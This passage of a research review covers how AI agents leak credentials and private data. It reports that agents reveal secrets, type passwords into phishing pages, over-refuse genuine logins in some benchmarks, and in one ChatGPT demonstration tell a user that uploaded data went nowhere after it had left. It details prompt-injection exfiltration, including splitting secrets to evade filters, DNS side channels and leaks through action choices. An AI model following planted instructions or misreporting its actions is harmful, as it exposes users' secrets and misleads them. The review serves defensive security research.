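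The test runs each of its 406 tasks in a fresh container with fake credentials. After each task that tests for leaked credentials, a program searches nine places for the fake values, including the agent's reply, outgoing messages, saved memory and the gateway's log.

All three platforms mask known types of credential in the text the user sees. But the gateway also logs every tool call in full, without masking. In ten of the tasks, the user later asked for something harmless, such as a list of recent tool calls to help with troubleshooting. The agent could then open the log and repeat the credentials in its reply. In Lampson's terms, the log is a storage channel, and masking the original reply doesn't close it. Niu and colleagues recommend masking the log as well.

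Secrets can leak in a similar way through the agent's saved memory, even without an attacker. In one group of tasks, a user debugging a connection asks the agent to save the main findings. The saved notes include a password, which can reappear when the user asks about the findings in a later conversation. In another group, which also needs no attacker, the agent reads credentials to fix a database and copies them into a guide for new employees later in the same conversation.

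Some leaks bypass the model. When a skill included a native plugin, which is code that runs inside the gateway, the attack succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with all five models. It always failed on SeClaw, which does not load such plugins. A safer model would not prevent this kind of leak, because the plugin can copy the credentials before the model receives any text.

The table covers the 146 tasks about credentials crossing a boundary they should not. The "leaked" columns give the average share of secrets that escaped, weighted so that database passwords and cloud keys count more than lesser credentials.

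| Model | OpenClaw: successful attacks | OpenClaw: secrets leaked | SeClaw: successful attacks | SeClaw: secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 68% | 30.1% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57% | 14.4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 65% | 50.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 42% | 41.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 33% | 17.1% | 6% |

The two measures can disagree because an agent may mask one credential and reveal another. With Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded less often against OpenClaw than against SeClaw, but OpenClaw leaked about five times as much. SeClaw's extra defenses helped some models much more than others. On the ten log tasks, SeClaw averaged 0.91 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.03 with Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 1 means that nothing leaked.

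Niu and colleagues found that closing one path could shift a leak to another. On OpenClaw, a model writes a notification as free text and can leave a credential out. SeClaw instead provides a form with required fields, and some models put the credential in those fields. None of the three platforms kept credentials with a broker.

### Passwords typed into the wrong page

An agent can also give away a password while doing what its user asked. Phishing messages trick people into entering passwords on fake websites, and *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these messages also work on agents.

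The benchmark uses 15 invented services, such as banks and shops, and eight kinds of warning sign, including misspelled addresses and browser security warnings. In 512 directed tasks, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to log in. In 256 autonomous tasks, the agent holds the details of all the user's accounts and has to sort an inbox, without being asked to log in anywhere. Half the tasks in each group are phishing and half are genuine. Ahmed and colleagues counted a leak only if the agent submitted account information to an unauthorized page.

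| Model | Directed: phishing tasks with a leak | Directed: genuine tasks not done | Autonomous: phishing tasks with a leak | Autonomous: genuine tasks not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
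| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

A seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked in 76.7% of directed phishing tasks. Every model leaked less when sorting an inbox but also left many genuine requests undone, which Ahmed and colleagues call false refusal. The label is a little harsh, since a user who asks only for a sorted inbox may not want the agent to log in to a bank.

When a login page led to a second page asking for identity or financial details, agents tended to enter those too, so one successful deception could expose much more than the user's password.

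The directed rates average over tasks with different kinds of security help. With no help, GPT-5-mini leaked in 71.9% of phishing tasks, and general advice to act safely barely changed that rate. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the service's official domain and told the agent to compare it with the page's address, the rate fell to 22.4%. The share of genuine logins it failed to complete also fell, from 25% to 1.6%. When users asked for caution in their own words, GPT-5-mini leaked far less but failed to complete nearly half of the genuine logins.

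The comparison changed both the information and the instruction. An agent that doesn't know a service's official domain can't tell that an address with the right name but a different ending is fake, so part of the original 71.9% was due to missing information, not poor judgment.

Some warning signs prevented leaks much more reliably than others. In directed tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked secrets on 9.4% of pages with a misspelled address and the same share of pages with a certificate warning, which browsers show when they cannot verify a site's identity. But it leaked on 90.6% of pages that had the correct address and no encryption. Claude Sonnet 5 never leaked after a certificate warning, but leaked on 87.5% of unencrypted pages. All seven models leaked on more than 80% of the unencrypted pages.

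Comparing domains cannot catch an unencrypted page, because the domain is correct. Unencrypted pages made up one-eighth of the phishing tasks, so an agent that fell for all of them and avoided every other trick would have a leak rate of 12.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 had exactly that rate when given the official domain, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 12.0%. In these leaks, unlike the others, the password is addressed to the real service, but anyone able to intercept the connection could read it.

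A third group of tasks tested what the agent did after spotting a fake link in a message about a real bill or account problem. The agent could find the genuine site through its own records. GPT-5-mini did best, logging in safely in 27.7% of the cases where this was possible. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked no secrets in these tasks but also never reached the genuine site.

### Clean replies and recorded traffic

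A user who reads only an agent's replies may not know that anything has leaked. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's replies with a record of its network traffic. They put a fake secret in the agent's context, then asked it to summarize a web page that contained an injected instruction to send the secret to another server.

The experiment varied where the injection appeared (the page's title, description, main text or links), whether the agent reached the page through a redirect, and whether the agent was to send the secret whole or in pieces. Each of the 16 combinations had 30 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%, and in 95% of those its final reply looked harmless. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

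The 88.1% counts every run in which a request arrived, whether or not it carried the secret. The first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs with injected instructions to send the whole secret at once, compared with 26.3% with instructions to send it in pieces. Splitting a secret therefore makes it harder for a filter to recognize, but it also made the agent fail more often, so the lower figure reflects both effects.

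Lan and colleagues then tested defenses on one combination, with 30 runs per defense. An instruction never to obey web content reduced the share of runs in which a request reached the attacker from 100% to 66.7%. Marking the page's text as untrusted had no effect by itself. A list of permitted domains blocked every request, although the agent still attempted one in every run.

The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small model, with almost no safety instructions and the secret in plain view, so these rates are not estimates for current products. The difference between what leaked in the agent's replies and what leaked in its traffic matters more, because it does not depend on how often the attack works. A safety test limited to the final text would have missed nearly all of these leaks.

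### Incidents in deployed assistants

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, let an outsider send an email whose contents made Copilot release data without the user clicking on anything, according to *EchoLeak* (2025). Copilot can read data including emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, let the data out through an automatic fetch that used a Microsoft domain on Copilot's approved list. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness of domain lists in its guide. Lan and colleagues' test could not have detected this weakness because their attacker's domain was not on the list.

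INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* marks Copilot as a hosted service, so Microsoft could fix the flaw on its own systems. Microsoft did so before the flaw became public, and *EchoLeak* reports no known use by attackers.

ChatGPT can run code in a closed environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data could still leave through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address for a website's name. The environment blocked ordinary connections but allowed DNS lookups, and the name being looked up can contain data.

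The researchers demonstrated the flaw with a customized version of ChatGPT that acted as a doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results, and the patient's name and the model's medical assessment reached the researchers' server. The user saw no request for permission and, on asking, got the reply that the data had not gone anywhere. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use.

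Microsoft has since disclosed more flaws in Copilot. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) dates from May, and a June record with the same title covers another flaw, CVE-2026-42824. According to the June record, an outsider could obtain information over a network, but Microsoft had fully fixed the problem and customers did not need to do anything. The record lists no known exploitation and does not explain how data could leave.

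### Were the channels covert?

Most known leaks used channels that the agent had permission to use. Agents are allowed to fill in login forms, fetch web pages, save notes and write logs, and the secrets went into the wrong form, page, note or log. The 1993 *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* defines communication as covert only if the security policy forbids it.

The ChatGPT flaw clearly meets that definition because OpenAI had forbidden the code environment to contact outside servers, and address lookups are not meant to carry messages. The 2025 Copilot flaw is harder to classify. Copilot's technical rules permitted the Microsoft domain, but Microsoft did not intend to let strangers collect private data through it. The June 2026 Copilot record has too little detail to tell whether the definition applies.

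None of the cases with a known channel relied on timing or on a coded choice between harmless actions. One likely reason is that attackers and researchers had easier options. The ChatGPT case fits this explanation, since the hidden path mattered only because the direct one was closed.

Another possible reason is that the studies could have missed hidden leaks. Niu and colleagues' program searched for exact copies of the fake credentials, so it could have counted an encoded password as safe. Ahmed and colleagues matched submitted values against the agent's stored account details. Lan and colleagues recorded web requests but did not test address lookups or timing. A secret hidden in the delays between permitted requests could have passed all three tests.

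Incident records have the same weakness. "No known exploitation" means nobody has found a case, and cases are harder to find when an attack gives the user no warning. Researchers discovered the Copilot and ChatGPT flaws described here by looking for them, so the number of reports also depends partly on where people look. We therefore can't use these records to estimate how often covert leaks occur or what share of all leaks they make up.

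A broker would keep a password or key out of many of these channels, but it would not keep out the laboratory results in the ChatGPT demonstration, because the assistant had to read them.

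## Tests of brokers that keep credentials away from the agent

### One request through a broker

When an agent holds its own key, the key can end up in logs, notes and fake login pages. A broker such as Docker's proxy avoids this by adding the key only after a request has left the sandbox. If the request is going to a domain that may receive the key, the proxy fetches the key from the developer's keychain (the operating system's password store), replaces the placeholder in the request with it and forwards the request.

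The proxy adds the key only if the domain matches and the request is encrypted. An outsider who gets the agent to send a request elsewhere therefore receives at most a dummy value.

Docker's own agent packages come with lists of domains. For other packages, the developer must approve the domains, and Docker records the approval outside the sandbox. If nobody is there to approve, the agent starts without the credential. Some settings weaken this protection. One type of stored secret can go to any domain that fits a wildcard pattern, and an optional package setting lets a real sign-in token into the sandbox.

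Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a stricter broker. Each job runs in a virtual machine with no network card, so all its traffic must pass through a program on the host computer. That program sends a secret only to exact host names and only in one header. On every connection it can read, it blocks the placeholder anywhere else and removes the real value, including several encoded forms, from replies. It also refuses any project file that already contains the secret. It looks up each host's address once, checks it and connects to that same address, so an attacker cannot switch addresses after the check.

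Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed, including one in which the program inserted a secret for the right host and blocked it in the wrong header. Feeding malformed input to 15 parts of the system exposed nine faults, which Ghosh fixed.

A broker is only useful if the agent can't break into it. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put the agent and the broker in separate virtual machines and use the processor's hardware to isolate them from each other and from the host. The design is meant to keep credentials out of reach even if the agent takes over its virtual machine's operating system. It is still a prototype because no commercial chip had the necessary Arm hardware when they built it.

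A service may still repeat a credential in its reply. To reduce this risk, Abdollahi and colleagues recommend public-key credentials, which let the broker send a signature instead of the secret, so the service has no secret key to repeat.

Storing many keys in one place also makes it a more attractive target. According to SANS, a security training organization, attackers in March 2026 compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for dozens of AI services. They stole keys and passwords affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

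### Limiting the request as well as the destination

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) argue in *CapSeal* that a general proxy which checks only a request's destination gives an agent too much freedom to redirect and reshape requests. Their broker grants narrow permissions instead.

The agent asks for permission to do something specific, such as submitting data in a fixed format to one path on one host. The broker follows its policy to grant the request, refuse it or require further approval. If it grants the request, it gives the agent a handle, which is a name for that permission. The handle works only in the current session, expires after a set time and has a maximum number of uses. Each time the agent uses it, the broker checks all these limits along with the host, path, size and format of the request. The broker adds the key only after these checks pass, and it removes credentials from the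 reply.

CapSeal is stricter still with SSH keys. Its broker checks the remote machine's identity against a stored record, then runs the remote command itself using an approved template. Jin and colleagues rejected Docker's approach of letting the agent request signatures, because it is hard to limit what an agent does with the signatures.

Limits on the number of uses and the size of replies also cap what the agent can learn, because they limit how many different replies it can receive. One of Jin and colleagues' examples allows SSH replies of up to 2,048 bytes, or 16,384 bits. That cap would not stop a single reply from repeating a 256-bit key, so the broker still has to remove the key.

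Jin and colleagues exclude side channels below the level of the protocol events the broker can see. Their claims therefore do not cover signals like the one Mullen sent on Multics, where one program detected another's use of memory. They also assume that the operating system keeps programs apart and that the attacker lacks administrator rights.

They compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly, using fixed prompts and scripted steps:

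| Test | Two systems with direct access | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web key revealed on request | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key revealed on request | 0% | 0% |
| Web key used outside its limits | 0% | 0% |
| SSH key used outside its limits | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 100% | 100% |

CapSeal made a difference only to the disclosure of web keys. The misuse tests provide no evidence that its limits on hosts, paths and commands help, because the systems without those limits did just as well. A useful test would need an attack that succeeds against an unprotected agent.

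The protection cost little time. CapSeal added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

### A company tests its own vault

Corvic AI staff tested their company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, in September 2026. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. Code in the vault's sandbox receives only the name of a connector, a record that links a stored credential to one outside service. When the code calls that service, the vault adds the credential.

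The two experiments used connectors for GitHub, which hosts software projects, and FRED, a database of economic statistics. In each, code in the sandbox ran a fixed set of probes, and Kenney and colleagues had written down the expected results in advance.

The GitHub connector worked. The service accepted a request as coming from a logged-in user, although the code that sent it contained no credential. The other probes looked for the credential where it should not be:

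- Among the sandbox's 20 environment variables, which programs often use to store keys, none had a suspicious name or contained text that matched a known type of credential.
- None of the 12 standard credential files that they looked for existed.
- Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential.
- OpenAI's interface rejected requests because they had no key, even while the GitHub connector was active.
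- Two internal addresses from which cloud computers can obtain credentials did not respond within six seconds.

All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but the FRED connector did not work. FRED requires its key in the web address, and the connector was set up to put it in a header, so FRED replied that the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues counted this as a functional fault rather than a security fault because it disclosed nothing.

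The failure also weakens the rest of the FRED experiment, because a vault that added no credential to any request would have produced the same results. The GitHub experiment is better evidence. Its successful login shows that the vault was adding a credential for GitHub, and the echo services and OpenAI still received none.

Sixteen probes can't show how often the vault fails. Kenney and colleagues did not repeat them or run many at once. They list several situations that they did not test:

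- redirects from one address to another
- a host name that changes its address between the check and the connection
- theft of the tokens that renew a login
- state that persists in a tool session
- tools that operate a web browser
- an approved service that an attacker has taken over

They also didn't verify how the vault encrypts and stores credentials, separates customers, controls administrators or keeps its logs. The probes were ordinary code, so the experiments didn't test what a hijacked agent could do through the vault. Kenney and colleagues think the most valuable next step is a test with an established prompt-injection benchmark.

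### Replacing values in the transcript

A broker protects the credentials it is given, but an agent may come across others while it works. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a log in which an agent listed the programs running on a computer. One program's command line contained a key, which then entered the agent's context.

SlotGuard is a program on the user's computer that replaces sensitive values in text with placeholders before the text goes to the company running the model. It restores the originals when a local tool needs them. Xia and Park assume that the company runs the model correctly but may keep what it receives.

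The stand-ins keep the features that a model needs in order to work. A path to a document about laying off Bob, in a folder called "legal", becomes a path to an unnamed sensitive document in "legal", still ending in ".pdf". A key becomes a random string in the same format. Let S be the key, Z its stand-in and M the features that SlotGuard keeps, such as the key's length and prefix. If SlotGuard picks Z at random from all strings with those features, then

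I(S; Z | M) = 0

so the stand-in reveals nothing about the key beyond its format. Repeated stand-ins and the surrounding text may still give something away.

Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 artificial sessions. Ordinary labeled placeholders left 23.5% of them exposed. These were the 200 credentials that Xia and Park had split into pieces, which could be put back together. SlotGuard, which tracks related pieces over a session, exposed none.

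They also measured how many of 200 tasks four models completed when they received different versions of the text:

| Model | Original text | Values removed | Labeled placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Models did badly with placeholders partly because they can misread a label such as "API_KEY" as a missing key, or copy it into a command where it does not fit. Docker offers custom placeholders to address a similar problem, since some agents check a key's format when they start.

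SlotGuard can protect only what it detects. In a separate test of 30 file names, its fixed rules found 40% of the sensitive ones. Adding a small local model raised this to 100%, but each check took about three-quarters of a second. The sessions were artificial, and Xia and Park did not test SlotGuard against an attacker who tries to reconstruct values from the surrounding text. They also say that SlotGuard does not stop a prompt injection from making the agent send data out.

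### A sidecar for healthcare agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes security for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit in March 2026 found 12 keys in one agent's startup file, including a GitHub token and credentials for the service that runs its model. On two machines, every user could read the file that held the agent's credentials.

Maiti keeps each agent's keys in a sidecar, a second container that runs beside the agent's own. The agent sends its requests to the sidecar, which adds the key and forwards them. The sidecar also restricts where requests can go, how many the agent can send and how large they can be.

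Maiti's abstract describes the whole architecture as deployed, but a later section lists the sidecar as part of a system the company was still moving to. The three versions already in use kept credentials in files on the agents' machines. After the audit, the company removed the keys from startup files and stopped other users from reading the credential files, but an agent could presumably still read its own. The audit therefore shows why a company might want a sidecar, but it doesn't show how well one works.

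Maiti notes that an attacker who takes over an agent would gain access to the sidecar but not to the keys. This is an improvement because an attacker can use a copied key from anywhere until someone cancels it, whereas access through the sidecar ends when the company shuts the agent down. Until then, the attacker can use the sidecar to send any request its rules allow.

### The broker as a confused deputy

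An agent can therefore misuse a secret that it cannot read. The broker follows the agent's instructions but uses its own authority, as the compiler did when it overwrote Tymshare's billing file. Hardy traces that incident to the compiler having authority from two sources. The user let it write to the user's files, and the system let it write to files in the compiler's directory, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file.

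The obvious fixes failed. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused to write to any file with the billing file's name, but other files needed protection too. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Eventually, the rule for opening a file contained at least fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

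Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

CapSeal's handles apply this idea to agents by combining a destination with permission to use it. But Hardy's solution also relies on the compiler's code to use the right capability for each job. An agent may hold one handle for reading email and another for making payments, and its model selects between them after processing everything in its context, including the email. Handles limit the harm an agent can do but can't ensure that it uses them as the user intended.

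*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences from Hardy's case. A model's decisions depend on its prompt and involve chance. Authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside a document or email rather than as an explicit command.

In its example, a user asks an agent to summarize invoices, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finances, without mentioning that the user allowed the first agent only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, although no secret has leaked. The service can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

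### Who chooses the destination

The worst case is a broker that will send a credential wherever the agent asks. An outsider who controls the agent can have such a broker send a random 256-bit key to the outsider's server, even though the agent has never seen the key. If the developer has fixed the destination instead, only the translation service receives the key.

The data-processing inequality does not limit this leak, because the key never passes through the agent. Searching the agent's context and memory would not find the key, so testing such a broker requires checking what other servers receive, as Kenney and colleagues did with the echo services.

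SlotGuard hides secrets from the model provider, but this does not solve the problem. Xia and Park describe checks that a stand-in is genuine and that a local tool needs the original, but they do not describe a rule that limits where each credential can be sent. An agent that follows a planted instruction might therefore cause SlotGuard to replace a stand-in with the real key in a message to the wrong recipient.

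Agents are also poor judges of destinations. In CredLeakBench, they readily typed passwords into fake login pages. A list of domains written beforehand does not depend on the agent's judgment. If the agent cannot change the list, this approach also fits the principle of robust declassification, which says that an attacker must not influence the release of a secret.

Restricting a credential to fixed destinations can still leave an agent with broad access. Docker's standard settings send a GitHub credential to six domains, including one where people publish snippets of text. This doesn't reveal the credential to anyone new, because GitHub already has it, but an agent can use it to change or publish anything the credential's owner could.

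### Secrecy and authority

Kenney and colleagues' own ratings separate the secrecy of a credential from the power it gives. They scored eight threats with and without a vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through outside text | 25 | 12 |
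| A credential goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too much power | 20 | 15 |
| An attacker reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| A log or error message reveals a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Someone sets up a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

The scores are judgments by the vault's makers, not measured probabilities. Even so, the makers rated the vault as little help against connectors that have too much power. That score falls by a quarter, while the score for pasted secrets falls by 84%. A credential that permits deleting files still permits it when a vault supplies the credential. The developer has to limit this power separately, by asking the service for a weaker credential or by checking each action.

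*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three widely available toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but by default they don't check whether the values in a particular call are allowed. An agent with permission to issue refunds can therefore choose the amount and the recipient.

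Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem in a simulated shop, using a fixed tool call in place of a hijacked model's output. The call was written to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain executed it. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a program that checks each call against rules the operator wrote in advance. ScopeGate blocked it because the new account was not on the operator's list.

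ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls designed to get past it, although an earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. In another test, a model used the reason for each refusal to plan its next attempt. It made 29 unauthorized calls over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused them all. Unlike CapSeal's tests of misuse, the payout test shows that the check makes a difference, because the call succeeded without it.

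These results depend on whether the operator can list the permitted values. That is easy for a shop with one bank account but harder for a business that pays new suppliers every week. The list must also come from a source the model cannot influence, or the injection that changes the payment could change the list.

A broker can also give the agent less power for each task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that turns a person's general permission into short-lived tokens, each limited to one part of a task and to one agent. A hijacked agent can do only what its current token allows. If that token only allows reading one mailbox, the agent can still misuse what it reads there, but it cannot make a payment.

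## Experiments on what an agent's actions reveal

A broker cannot protect the questions, records and messages that an agent has to read. Several experiments tested whether an observer who received none of that material could still learn private facts in it by watching the agent's actions.

### Inferring a question from the links an agent follows

Suppose a user asks a research agent why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 for children. A website offers the agent one page on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms. The agent requests the second page because it is looking into immune responses. The website's owner sees the request and learns something about the user's question, even though the agent never sent it.

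*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an observer could work out from a series of such choices. It tested four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash). The agents answered 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and 378 turns of conversation written for 26 user profiles. They worked from a stored copy of about 42,000 web pages, roughly 2,600 of which linked to the observer's website. The observer saw only the requests to this website and did not know the user's question or the subject of the page that had led the agent there.

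Liang and colleagues scored the observer's reconstructions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if most of the recovered ideas are correct and few of the true ones are missing. The average was 0.89 for the StackExchange questions, 0.79 for the questions in the conversations, and 0.80 for facts about the users, such as where they lived or what they did for work. The observer needed about six or seven probes per question.

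The information came from the agents' choices. When Liang and colleagues substituted a random choice for each one made by Codex running GPT-5.5, the observer's score on StackExchange questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10. An observer who saw no choices and knew only the general subject area scored 0.13.

The averages exclude runs in which the observer received no readable signal (6% of runs on StackExchange questions and 17% on conversation turns). The scoring also gives half credit for near misses. More importantly, Liang and colleagues put the links on pages that agents had visited early in trial runs. A real observer would need to control such a page or add a link to it. The scores therefore measure how much an agent's choices reveal to someone who can already watch them, but not how often an observer would be able to watch.

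A few choices can reveal a question because people mostly ask about familiar subjects. Seven choices among four options can distinguish at most 4<sup>7</sup>, or 16,384, possibilities. That may be enough to identify a medical topic, but it would barely narrow down a random 256-bit key. Recovery also varied by subject, with average scores on StackExchange of 0.93 for finance and 0.63 for technology.

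A user would have had little reason to suspect anything, since with Codex and GPT-5.5, answers covered 87% of the ideas in the reference answers under observation, compared with 93% in normal runs. For comparison, Liang and colleagues also tried planting instructions to send private data outright, which delivered the complete data in only 0.38% of attempts.

### Six kinds of signal

A smaller experiment compared six signals that an observer might use. An agent had four possible sources of information, one of which matched what it needed, and the observer tried to identify the match. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

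| What the observer records | Theoretical size | Runs with a signal | Signals read correctly | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request arrives | 1 bit, used twice | 95.8% | 89.6% | 12.6 seconds |
| Which link the agent chooses | 2 bits | 98.7% | 93.8% | 6.4 seconds |
| How many requests arrive | 2 bits | 90.2% | 73.5% | 15.8 seconds |
| The order of three requests | 2.6 bits | 94.1% | 67.9% | 14.2 seconds |
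| When a request arrives | 2 bits | 87.3% | 58.6% | 26.5 seconds |
| How much data the agent fetches | 2 bits | 41.5% | 62.4% | 9.3 seconds |

The choice of link was the fastest and most reliable signal. Timing was the least accurate because ordinary network delays vary. The amount of data often gave no signal, since many agents fetch a whole file even if they need only one part.

These accuracies imply rough sizes in bits. Let e be the share of signals that the observer misreads, and suppose the errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. A signal with four equally likely values then conveys

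2 − e log<sub>2</sub>(3/e) − (1 − e) log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − e)) bits

For the choice of link, e is 0.062 and the result is about 1.6 bits. For timing, e is 0.414 and the result is about 0.4 bits. Dividing by the time needed gives roughly 0.24 bits per second for links and 0.014 for timing. Both rates are acceptable in most settings by the Defense Department's 1985 thresholds, but the link rate is high enough that the department's advice about recording applies.

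The agents were not trying to signal to anyone, so these figures are not upper limits. Mullen's two programs on Multics were trying to signal, and they passed readable text through timing alone. An agent under an attacker's control might do better than 58.6%.

The theoretical size poorly predicts how much an observer learns in practice. When Liang and colleagues increased the number of links from four to sixteen, the theoretical size doubled to 4 bits, but accuracy fell to 50%. By the same calculation, each choice conveyed only about 1 bit. When the sixteen links also overlapped in meaning, accuracy fell to 13%.

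Someone who can watch an agent's internet connection, such as an internet provider, can learn about a user's prompts without running a website. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*. Research agents contacted between 70 and 140 domains, and the addresses and times of those contacts were enough to recover over 73% of the knowledge in users' prompts, by the researchers' own similarity measure. Over several sessions, the observer could also infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Visiting a narrower range of domains or disguising the traffic made the attack 29% less effective on average.

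### Defences that inspect text and labels

Liang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with four existing defences:

- Spotlighting marks web text as untrusted before the model reads it.
- Firewalls removes suspicious instructions from incoming text and unnecessary private details from outgoing requests.
- Task Shield checks whether each action contributes to the user's task.
- FIDES labels data and checks those labels before each tool call.

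None of the defences reduced the observer's average score by more than 0.03. With FIDES, the score on StackExchange questions was 0.87, compared with 0.89 without any defence. The defences made readable signals less common, but by at most seven percentage points.

The requests contained no text that a filter would flag as private. An agent researching immune responses requested a page about immune responses, which was a reasonable step in its task, so the request should also pass a relevance check.

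Costa and colleagues had acknowledged that explicit secrecy does not cover the agent's choice of action, and the result for FIDES confirms this limit. Liang and colleagues labelled the user's question confidential, so a strict policy could have blocked every later request to a public website. But the observer received a readable signal in 92% of StackExchange runs, so the policy they tested must have let most requests through. Blocking them would have prevented this leak but also stopped the agent from doing the research.

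### Fetching pages the agent may not need

If an agent fetched the same pages for every question, its requests would reveal nothing about what its user had asked. Liang and colleagues propose a defence, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval, that partly achieves this.

When the agent opens a page, the defence fetches every resource the page links to and stores copies. The agent then chooses among the copies without sending any more requests. If the agent needs something not in the store, the defence fetches it together with other pages picked independently of the task, in random order.

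| What the observer recovered | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange questions: guesses that were correct | 87% | 29% |
| StackExchange questions: true ideas found | 92% | 91% |
| StackExchange questions: F1 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Facts about users: guesses that were correct | 75% | 27% |
| Facts about users: true facts found | 87% | 99% |
| Facts about users: F1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

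The defence hides the truth among false leads, so the observer still finds almost every true idea but can no longer tell which ones are true. This is much better than no protection, but a list in which about three in ten entries are true could still harm a patient if one of those entries is a diagnosis.

Some information still leaks because the first page the agent fetches, and any pages it needs later, depend on the question. Liang and colleagues tested the defence against their existing attack, so an observer who adapted to the defence might do better. The defence more than quadrupled the number of pages fetched, and it increased the model's running time by about 30% and the text it processed by 10% to 30%.

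### Requests that the agent never needed

Some agent software sends extra requests that reveal information instead of hiding the real request. To save time, it predicts which tool calls the model will make next and starts them before the model has chosen. If a prediction is wrong, the software discards the result, but the outside service has already received the request.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Tool Calls*, give the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The software searches for the relevant law, which the agent uses in its answer. It also searches for available apartments and personal loan rates, which the agent does not use. The user never mentioned moving or needing money, but the companies behind the apartment and loan services now have records that suggest both.

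Mohammadi and colleagues gave an observer model, Claude Opus 4.7, the record of requests that outside services had received and asked it to pick the sensitive subject of each task from a list. In the first experiment, the calls that the agent finally used were the same in every run, so any difference came from the extra ones. The observer identified the subject in 44% of runs without extra calls and 97% of runs with them. Random guessing among the 30 possible subjects would have been right about 3% of the time.

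The effect was smaller when a model planned the tasks live. Recovery rose from 34% without extra calls to 49% with them, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested 150 tasks with 150 possible subjects, where recovery was 8.0% without extra calls and 10.4% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The experiment with fixed calls shows clearly that abandoned requests can reveal a subject, but it probably overstates how much they add in ordinary use.

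The table shows how often the observer identified the subject under different controls.

| Control on calls made in advance | Fixed plan, 30 tasks | Live planner, 30 tasks | Live planner, 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
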